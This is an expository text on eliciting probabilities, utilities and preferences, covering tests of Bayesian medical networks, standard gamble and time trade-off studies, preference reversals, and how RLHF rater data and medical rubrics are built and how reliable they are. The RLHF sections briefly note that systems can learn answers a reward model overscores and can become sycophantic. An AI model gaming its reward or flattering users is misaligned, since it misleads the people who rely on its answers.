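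The Dutch researchers, van der Gaag and colleagues, had saved the records of 156 patients from 1978 to 1985 for testing, so they could compare the esophageal cancer network with something other than the experts' opinions. They tested the part of the network that works out which of six stages the cancer has reached.

First, they compared the oncologists' probabilities with frequencies in the records. The records had enough information to estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities. For each one, the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval,

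p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the frequency in the records and n is the number of patients it is based on. The oncologists' answer fell inside the interval for 250 of the 368 probabilities, or 68%. If all their answers had been exactly right, we would expect a figure closer to 95%.

The 68% is hard to interpret because many of the frequencies came from very few patients. One interval, based on five patients, ran from 17% to 100%, so almost any estimate above 17% would have passed. But if none of five patients had a feature, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, and an oncologist's sensible estimate of 5% would fail.

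The researchers then entered each patient's symptoms and test results into the network and compared the most likely stage with the recorded one. The two stages matched for only 80 patients, or 51%. The researchers say results in this range are common in first tests of such systems. They went through the records with the oncologists to find out what had gone wrong.

The records were partly at fault. The oncologists now thought that ten of the recorded stages were wrong. For some other patients, the record gave test results from before surgery but a stage based on what surgeons found during it. Many records also included whether the cancer had spread to lymph nodes near the celiac trunk, an artery in the upper abdomen, but not how doctors had determined this. The network couldn't use this information, because the only test it included for these nodes was a type of keyhole surgery that few of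 the patients were likely to have had.

The researchers corrected the records and added three variables for other tests that check whether the cancer has spread. They also entered facts that the records did not link to a test, an average of 0.4 per patient. The network now matched the recorded stage for 132 of the same 156 patients, or 85%.

The 85% may be too high for new patients, because van der Gaag and colleagues chose the new variables after seeing where the network failed on these patients. They felt that the first test would not bias the second, because they had checked and corrected every patient's record, whether or not the network had been right. This guards against correcting only the records that made the network look bad, but it doesn't remove the bias from choosing the variables this way.

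The ten wrong stages can explain at most ten of the 52 additional matches. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from giving the network more information, some of which helps define the stage. The stage depends on where the cancer has spread, so a doctor who enters a known spread to certain lymph nodes has already done part of the staging.

New patients would have provided a fairer test, but the institute would have needed about two years to treat another 156. The researchers also concede that the records were not fully independent of the experts, because the old patients came from the oncologists' own hospital, though they doubted that the oncologists could remember patients from so long ago in enough detail to matter. They call the evaluation preliminary and say the network needs more extensive tests.

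### Moving a system to another hospital

A system can also do well where its builders work and badly elsewhere. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) covers 6,962 cases of abdominal pain at three Scottish hospitals. A diagnostic computer program was right in 48–59% of cases and an amended version in 56–62%, while the doctors were right in 65%.

Hasman describes two problems that arose when the Leeds program moved to other hospitals. Doctors there used some medical terms differently, which changes how often a finding appears with each disease. Hospitals also differ in which patients they receive. In the Leeds trial, 85 patients had appendicitis and 149 had non-specific pain. Suppose these are the only two possible diagnoses, and a patient's findings are four times as likely with appendicitis as with non-specific pain. The odds of appendicitis are then 4 × 85/149, or about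 2.3 to 1, which is a probability of 70%. At a hospital with seven cases of non-specific pain for every case of appendicitis, the odds are 4 × 1/7 and the probability is 36%. A program that kept the Leeds figures would still diagnose appendicitis in such patients, and would be wrong about 64% of them.

Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula have no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. This goes further than the results, which are good evidence only against using those two programs at those hospitals. A program that uses Bayes' formula can only be as accurate as its probabilities, and a hospital could replace those with its own.

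### Whether patients benefit

Even an inaccurate program might help patients if using it leads doctors to work more carefully. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared results at eight centers before they had the Leeds program and while doctors could use it, covering more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The accuracy of the initial diagnosis rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The rate of operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and mortality among all patients fell by 22%.

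These are the outcomes that matter to patients, and the changes are large. But the study had no comparison group over the same period, so it can't separate the program's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. For instance, doctors also began recording symptoms on a structured form and receiving feedback on their performance. Reviewing such studies in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) credits much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback. Hasman also thinks the form improved doctors' diagnoses, probably because it led them to collect more of the relevant information. A trial could isolate the program's effect by giving some hospitals only the form and the feedback, and others the program as well.

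Despite these results, few doctors used the program. Hasman points out that it took five minutes per patient, so a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients a day would have spent 75 to 100 minutes on it. Attempts to make it more useful by adding more conditions reduced its performance. Doctors may also see no need for advice. In a study of a system for treating fractures, trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct. Hasman expected doctors to use such programs widely only once the programs were part of patient record systems.

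Pathfinder found a different use. By 1991, a commercial version called Intellipath was helping practicing pathologists and also teaching new ones.

### Medical networks today

Researchers now publish many hundreds of new Bayesian networks a year, and medicine is a popular subject. Kyrimi, Neves and colleagues (2020), in *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development*, complain that most medical networks are published without an explanation of how the diagram was built or why it is right. They think doctors and patients need a clear explanation before they will accept a network. They propose standard patterns for building diagrams, such as one that separates a condition from the test that measures it. Applying these patterns to published networks made the diagrams clearer, but this doesn't show that the diagnoses would be more accurate.

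In *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users*, Perkins, Tai and Marsh also argue that doctors make little use of networks whose assumptions only the developers understand. They propose presenting each network with the evidence for and against it and the relevant factors its builders left out. A doctor could then criticize the network without being an expert on Bayesian networks.

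Drury and colleagues cite inadequate data as a major barrier to the wider use of Bayesian networks in medical research. Testing a network properly also requires data. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 article, recommends checking a network's predictions numerically, having an expert review its arrows, and then testing it on a separate group of patients. The 2002 evaluation of the esophageal cancer network did not reach that last step.

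A high accuracy rate is imprecise when it comes from a small test. *Bayesian Networks to Support Decision-Making for Immune-Checkpoint Blockade* reports that a network for head and neck cancer correctly predicted 84% of treatment decisions, but with only 25 patients in the test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. The article compares this with an earlier network that proposed the right antibiotic for up to 85% of 1,203 patients, a result with a margin of only about two percentage points either way.

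The two percentages also measure different things. According to the article, choosing an antibiotic for a bacterial infection is more a matter of fact than choosing a cancer treatment. A laboratory test can show whether a drug kills the bacteria, but patients with the same tumor may reasonably want different treatments. A network that predicts doctors' decisions may therefore still recommend the wrong treatment for some patients.

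## Asking people for values instead of probabilities

A system that recommends treatments needs to know how good or bad each patient would find the possible outcomes. Decision analysts and health economists measure these values, called utilities, by asking people to make imaginary choices.

### Turning a health state into a number

Health researchers usually set the utility of death at 0 and the utility of full health at 1. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in some health state for certain and taking a treatment that gives full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer changes p until the person has no preference. The two options must then have the same expected utility:

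utility of the health state = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The time trade-off removes the risk. The person compares Y years in the health state with a shorter time, X years, in full health. If the two seem equally good, the utility of the health state is X/Y. Interviewers most often set Y at 10 years, according to *The time horizon matters*. A simpler approach, willingness to pay, is to ask how much someone would pay for better health.

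Suppose a dialysis patient expects to live another 20 years. She would accept up to a 9% risk of immediate death from a kidney transplant that would otherwise give her full health, so her utility for life on dialysis is 0.91 by the standard gamble. She would also give up 5.4 of her 20 years to spend the rest in full health, so her utility is 14.6/20, or 0.73, by the time trade-off. *Overcoming inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits* (Kontodimopoulos and Niakas, 2006) reports these utilities as the averages among 504 Greek dialysis patients.

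The gap matters because health economists judge treatments by the quality-adjusted life years they add, which are years multiplied by utility. A transplant that gives a patient twenty years of full health instead of dialysis adds 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 quality-adjusted life years by the standard gamble and 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 by the time trade-off, three times as many.

The 0.73 involves some guesswork. Only three of the 32 dialysis centers that Kontodimopoulos and Niakas approached immediately allowed the usual questions, and staff elsewhere objected to asking patients about the age at which they would die. The researchers therefore left the number of years out of the questions and calculated the answers as if every patient would live to 80.

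They also asked patients whether they would pay €15,000 for a transplant, and then how much they would pay at most. The median was €10,000, and 40.5% would pay nothing, although this includes anyone who refused the €15,000 and didn't name a lower figure. Answers in money also depend on how much money people have. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* reports that patients with aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) would pay an average of $116,200 for perfect health. Patients with higher incomes offered more, but income made no difference to their time trade-off answers.

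Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tried to explain why the standard gamble usually gives higher utilities. People tend to give losses more weight than gains, and to overweight small probabilities. If losses count λ times as much as gains, and we ignore the distortion of probabilities, the corrected standard gamble is

utility = p / (p + λ(1 − p))

Correcting for loss aversion with λ = 2 lowers the 0.91 for dialysis to 0.83. But giving up years of life is also a loss, so the same correction lowers the time trade-off from 0.73 to 0.57 and widens the gap. Lipman and colleagues measured how each of 99 students weighed losses, probabilities and distant years of life. When they corrected for all of these, the differences between the methods disappeared for the three health states they tested.

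This is some evidence that both questions measure the same underlying value. But the correction removes people's extra dislike of losses, which a patient might consider a good reason to refuse a gamble. Lipman and colleagues take no position on whether that dislike is irrational.

### How Pathfinder got its utilities

Pathfinder needed a utility for each pairing of a patient's actual disease with the pathologist's diagnosis. With about 60 diseases, that makes about 3,600 pairs. Nathwani grouped together diseases that had the same treatment and outlook, which produced 36 groups and left 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. He and Heckerman then broke many of the utilities into parts, such as the harm of a disease when doctors treat it correctly, the harm of delaying treatment, and the harm of treating someone who doesn't need it. This avoided more than 80% of the remaining questions. Assessing the utilities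 still took about 60 hours, compared with about 85 for building the network.

Although Heckerman and Nathwani believed that the utilities should be the patient's, Nathwani supplied them himself because he knew the consequences of correct and incorrect diagnoses. He realized that his first answers were not those of a typical patient. Experts like to distinguish diseases that have the same treatment because this helps research, and they also find mistakes embarrassing and worry about lawsuits. To set these concerns aside, he imagined that he had each disease.

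The utilities had to put harms ranging from a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics to a missed cancer on one scale, which is hard. If the price of a risk were always proportional to its size, someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would accept certain death for $10 million. The builders used a model by the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which the price is proportional to the risk only when the risk is small, typically below 1 in 1,000.

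Nathwani first said how much he would pay to avoid various chances of death. His median answer implied a value of $20 million for his life, or $20 per micromort. He then put prices on minor harms. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that harm counted as five micromorts. For major harms, he imagined having a disease such as Hodgkin's that a doctor had mistaken for mononucleosis, and being offered a magic pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly. He measured the harm by the highest risk of death he would accept from the pill, as in a standard gamble.

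The conversion from dollars to micromorts is the weakest step. The chances of death in the questions ranged from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000, all at or above the level where the price per micromort need not stay constant in Howard's model. Nathwani's answers also fit a constant price only to within a factor of two, so the antibiotics could reasonably count as anything from 2.5 to ten micromorts.

It is also hard to know how well a healthy doctor can imagine being ill. In the Greek survey, patients whose earlier transplant had failed were willing to pay about 60% more for another than other patients were for their first. The experience may have made them value a transplant more, or they may have valued it more from the start.

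### When people prefer one bet and pay more for the other

Pathfinder's method assumes that questions about money and questions about risk measure the same preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had found a case where such an assumption fails. They gave people pairs of bets like this one:

| | Safer bet | Riskier bet |
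|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% chance of $4 | 33% chance of $16 |
| Chance of losing | 1% chance of $1 | 67% chance of $2 |
| Average result | $3.95 | $3.94 |

People first chose the bet in each pair that they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. If both answers come from the same utilities, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Many did the opposite:

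| Participants | Bets | Price | Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Imaginary | Lowest selling price | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% of pairs |
| 66 | Imaginary | Highest buying price | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 | Real | Lowest selling price | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed themselves every time they had chosen the safer bet.

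Careless answers can't explain this. Suppose people have one true preference for each pair and make independent mistakes when choosing and when pricing. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safer bet, then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

where a and d are the shares of pairs in which both answers favor the safer bet or both favor the riskier one, and b and c are the shares with each kind of reversal. In the first experiment, a was 8.5% and d was 45.9%, which makes the right-hand side 0.29. But p(1 − p) can never be more than 0.25. The results of the other two experiments are also too high.

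Lichtenstein and Slovic think people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance of losing. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment supports this explanation. People set higher prices for the riskier bet when its prize was larger, but the size of the prize didn't affect their choices. A larger possible loss made people choose the safer bet but didn't affect prices.

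The 14 people in the last experiment played for money on a roulette wheel. They saw every bet three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third time. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the 11 who had reversed themselves and urged them to be consistent. Six changed an answer fairly easily. Three changed only after the researchers showed them how someone could exploit their answers, and two refused to change.

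In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student gave answers that someone could exploit. He chose the safer of two bets all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the riskier bet and 400 for the safer one. According to those answers, he would buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for 400. He would end up with neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the same trades could then be repeated.

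The way a question is asked can also change the probabilities people give, but we can eventually compare those probabilities with outcomes to see which way of asking produces more accurate numbers. We have no comparable way to check whether the student's choices or his prices were right.

### Asking the same moral question again

People can also answer differently when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

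In one of the repeated pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant, had waited five years for it, had one elderly dependent, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years, had no dependents, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. The 52 participants in the larger of two studies chose A 53% of the time. On average, each person gave their own more common answer 86% of the time, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. For three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, the average was over 99%.

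The changed answers don't seem to come from haste, since for the controversial pairs they took longer than people's usual answers. People changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Someone indifferent between two patients may choose either one without having changed their mind. Answers in these close cases are the least repeatable, but they also reveal the most about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

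Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap probably understates how much more people differ from each other than from themselves, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so probably contained less error. Even for an imaginary participant who always followed the same rule, models from separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

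Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models trained on one person's answers made more mistakes for people whose answers were less stable, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

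Some participants relied more and more on the factor that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore this change if participants were getting tired, but follow it if they had worked out what they cared about. We can't tell which happened from the choices alone.

Asking for reasons gives more information, but it can also change the answer. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which four people, while explaining their views, changed their minds about whether something mattered. Two did so when the interviewer asked why a patient's dependents were or were not important.

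### What unstable answers mean

One view is that people have stable preferences and that every question measures them with some error. The near-perfect agreement on easy kidney cases fits this view, and so does the fact that Lipman and colleagues got two methods to agree. If this view is right, researchers can ask several times, average the answers and correct for known biases. But averaging removes only random errors. If the 173 participants had priced the same bets a hundred times, their average prices would have been very precise but would still have contradicted their choices.

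Another view is that people often have no ready-made preference and form one when asked. In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that if different procedures rank the same options differently, it is unclear in what sense preferences exist at all. Simon et al. (2008) cite a 1993 comparison by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in which preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff also studied cases where people may have no preference until asked.

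On this view, a good interviewer helps people build preferences they can stand by. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney advised people to work out what they want to achieve before they look at the options. An interviewer can also explain the trade-offs, ask the question in several ways and point out contradictions. But people may end up adopting the interviewer's preferences. Nine of the 11 people whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers under increasing pressure, and we can't tell whether the new answers were better or the people were just giving in.

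A more radical view is that preferences are the wrong thing to measure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference shows only which option someone ranks higher, not why. The reason matters when a system has to handle new cases. One of the people interviewed about kidneys used the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life. A model trained only on that person's choices might give weight to work itself and put a healthy retired patient at the back of the queue.

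Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always put their values on a single scale. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country should decide the choice, but it may not. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

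They suggest modeling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options separately by each value, such as freedom and security, then weighs these judgments against each other as far as possible, and then decides. Some options may remain unranked. They also want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' role and that the people affected have agreed on, rather than anyone's preferences.

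These are good reasons to ask people for more than a choice, but measurement is still difficult because people's reasons can change too, as the interviews about kidneys show. A hospital with one kidney has to give it to someone even if the patients' claims can't be ranked, so it still needs a rule for such cases.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published from 2016 to 2024. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. The 82% may overstate how common this is in the field as a whole, because they found the papers by looking for work that cited four well-known papers, most of them about training AI on human feedback.

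### Checking values without an outcome

A researcher can still check whether someone's answers are consistent with each other. If a patient values the same health state at 0.91 in a standard gamble and 0.73 in a time trade-off, or if someone prefers one bet but would pay more for the other, at least one answer should be reconsidered. The check doesn't show which one. Passing it also proves little about whether the person's values are good, because someone who always gave the kidney to the heavier patient would be consistent too.

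Asking the same questions on different days shows which answers are stable enough for a system to rely on. The kidney results suggest that one survey is enough for clear cases, but that researchers should ask about difficult ones several times. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, but it would be a mistake to give people more weight for giving the same answers each time. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose decisions depended on fewer factors were more stable, so favoring stable people would favor those with simple rules, whether or not the rules were good.

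The most demanding check is whether people stand by an answer after reflecting on it. A researcher could show people the arguments on both sides and the contradictions in their own answers, let them revise, and ask again weeks later. If the new answers last, and people who talked to different interviewers change in similar ways, they are less likely to reflect a passing mood or one interviewer's influence. None of these experiments did all of this. Lichtenstein and Slovic persuaded nine people to be consistent, but didn't report asking them again later. Boerstler's and Keswani's teams asked repeatedly, but didn't confront people with their changed answers between sessions.

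## Learning values from raters' comparisons of AI answers

AI developers rarely ask people for utilities. They show raters several answers to the same request, ask which is best, and train the AI system to give the kind of answers raters prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From comparisons to scores

Developers disclose little about how they use raters' comparisons today (*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 2026), so an older account is still useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

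OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors first wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts (requests to the AI system), and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate such answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

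The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. Finally, they had the AI system answer more prompts and trained it to get higher scores. They added a penalty for departing too far from the version that imitated the contractors, because a system can otherwise learn to give answers that the reward model scores too highly.

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

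P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If raters choose A 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C 75% of the time, the gaps add up to 2.2, so they should prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

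During training, the reward model's penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. This is the logarithmic score for forecasts. The reward model is therefore forecasting raters' choices, and researchers can check its forecasts. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. This check measures how well the models predict raters' choices, even though some of those choices may be bad.

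### What the formula assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, which include a single score for each answer and no differences between raters. The formula allows for error by assuming that people sometimes choose the answer with the lower score, and do so more often when the scores are close. This fits the kidney experiments, where people changed their minds most often about patients with nearly equal claims. However, the formula doesn't separate a shared bias from a preference. If raters tend to pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, longer answers get higher scores.

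A single score for each answer also cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. A rater might choose A over B because A is more accurate, B over C because B is clearer, and C over A because C is shorter.

Differences between raters disappear too. A preference rate of 75% could mean that every rater chooses A three times out of four, or that three quarters of the raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The score gap is 1.1 in both cases. Asking the same raters again would distinguish them. More generally, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparing answers in pairs can't reveal the mix of preferences among raters, and that identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers.

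### How rating compares with expert elicitation

AI developers follow some of the advice from expert elicitation. They select raters and give them instructions, and some now recruit specialists. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public data set from the chipmaker NVIDIA, more than 6,400 people compared over 40,000 pairs of answers. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

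Defining the question for raters is harder. OpenAI first asked InstructGPT's raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to guess how people would use the answer. OpenAI therefore switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content. Pathfinder's experts made the same kind of change when they replaced "rare" with a count of cells.

The main question of which answer is better was open to interpretation. When a user asked for something harmful, OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model had therefore learned from answers to a different question than the one raters answered in the final evaluation. Raters also had to infer what the user wanted, because they had not written most of the prompts.

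Wording can change people's answers even when the goal is fixed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes taken by a simulated vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One route can earn more points so far while the other shows better decisions. Training people to apply one of these standards brought their choices close to it. Changing only the question also moved choices toward the intended standard, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. When trained people judged a new task, the effect of training disappeared for one standard, perhaps because they were tired.

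Some developers screen raters with check questions. For *HPSv3* (2025), which scores AI-generated images, raters first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This resembles a test with seed questions, except that the artists' taste determines the correct answer. This screening excludes careless raters, but also careful ones who like different pictures. Someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of pairs in general would still fail more than a third of the time.

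NVIDIA's raters recorded the strength of their preference on a six-point scale, which ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explained it in a sentence or two. Few older rating methods gave researchers this much information. But the scale had no option for equally good answers, and it didn't record the raters' confidence, which is different from strength of preference. A rater can be sure that one answer is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better without having checked the facts.

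NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each pair and then kept the three that agreed most. Suppose five raters give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favor the first answer. The last three agree most, so the data set records that the second answer is better and omits the ratings of the two people who clearly preferred the first. If even the closest three differed by more than two points, the researchers removed the pair. Unlike Cooke's weights, which depend on known answers, this filter removes ratings for being in the minority. That is reasonable if those raters overlooked a factual error, but not if they wanted something different from an answer.

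The most obvious omission from this data is repeated ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, say that widely used data sets rarely have the same person rate the same answer twice. They recommend repeating some items, rewording others and changing the order of the answers. Even a small set of repeats would show how much of the disagreement between raters comes from people contradicting themselves.

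### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But they calculated it after removing the ratings and pairs with the most disagreement, so it is weak evidence of how often raters agreed before the removal.

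People don't agree with themselves much more often. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later:

| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
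| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

If everyone had the same chance p of picking the answer they favored and chose independently each time, a person's two choices would match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A 68% match rate gives p = 0.8, so one choice in five would go against the person's own leaning. This calculation ignores switches to "about the same", which the table counts as changes. The sample is also too small to show that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones. Even so, these participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted.

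Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing data sets. In PRISM, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In a case like this, the rater may have no opinion to measure. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

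When the same person scored two similar prompts in PluriHarms, the scores were at least 15 points apart 36% of the time. This overstates how inconsistent people were, because in four of the seven pairs one prompt really was more harmful. In the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, the scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time.

When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the results too lenient. But part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from how they measured consistency, since a rater who gives almost everything 100 has little room for contradiction.

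### Long and confident answers

Asking people the same question again can't reveal a bias that affects them in the same way every time. In an early experiment, reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had AI models answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone. Judging by the researchers' own check of 300 examples, raters missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. When other raters scored overall quality, refusals lowered the score much more than factual errors did. The models are long out of date, but it is still easier to notice an answer's tone than to check its facts.

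Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 comparisons of medical answers by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored answers on several criteria from −2 to +2. For about 5,000 comparisons, the researchers could check whether the same clinician had given the preferred answer a better score:

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
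|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Accuracy | 61% | 37% | 2% |

The table shows that clinicians rarely preferred an answer they considered more harmful or less accurate. This supports a milder conclusion than Elhassan and colleagues' claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But when two answers are equally safe, the choice has to depend on something else, so a developer who sees only the choice can't tell whether safety decided it.

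The preferred answers also tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. The researchers call these surface features, though an incomplete answer can be unsafe if it leaves out a warning. Clinicians gave failing scores for harmlessness to 50% of the longer answers, compared with 23% of the shorter ones. Some of that gap may come from harder cases needing longer answers.

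Another worry is that systems trained on preferences can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. Elhassan and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this but didn't measure it themselves.

### What written criteria settle

A developer can ask experts to write down what a good answer must contain, instead of asking them which answer is better. OpenAI did this in 2025 for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped build the test, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A list of criteria with points is called a rubric.

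Suppose a parent asks about a fever in a three-week-old baby, which needs urgent medical attention. An invented rubric might score two answers like this:

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to seek emergency care now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +3 | No | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting a day | −8 | No | Yes |
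| Total | | 12 | −3 |

A rater in a hurry might prefer the long answer because it has more detail. The rubric replaces that overall impression with narrower questions, most of which two people can answer the same way. It also expresses value judgments as points, which other physicians can see and dispute, although no medical outcome could prove that emergency advice deserves exactly ten points.

Physicians still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people guessing at that rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time. The physicians' 77.5% agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from chance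 to perfect agreement. OpenAI reported lower agreement between physicians, 55–75%, probably because its measure weighted met and unmet criteria equally.

Very little of this came from some physicians being stricter than others, which explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. Missing information mattered more:

| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
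| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians evidently can agree on how an AI system should handle a medical question that has no clear answer. As with eliciting probabilities, it helps to ask a complete question. But the type of uncertainty in a question explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Since no physician judged the same case twice, nobody knows how much of the rest comes from physicians contradicting themselves.

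Criteria also depend on who writes them. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians wrote separate rubrics for the same cases, and researchers used each rubric to rank ten outputs from a clinical AI system. Typical rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.57, meaning the two rubrics put 69–79% of pairs of outputs in the same order. InstructGPT's raters agreed about as often without a rubric. The tasks differed, but the similar agreement rates suggest that using a rubric can move disagreement from rating the answers to writing the rubric.

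Later medical tests have kept the approach and changed some details. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that its scoring adjusts for answer length. In a German test, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed fairly well about whether answers were correct (a kappa of 0.61) but much less about how difficult the questions were (0.21 on a similar scale). For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 matching decisions. They often disagreed about plausible answers that left out important details, such as when to seek emergency care.

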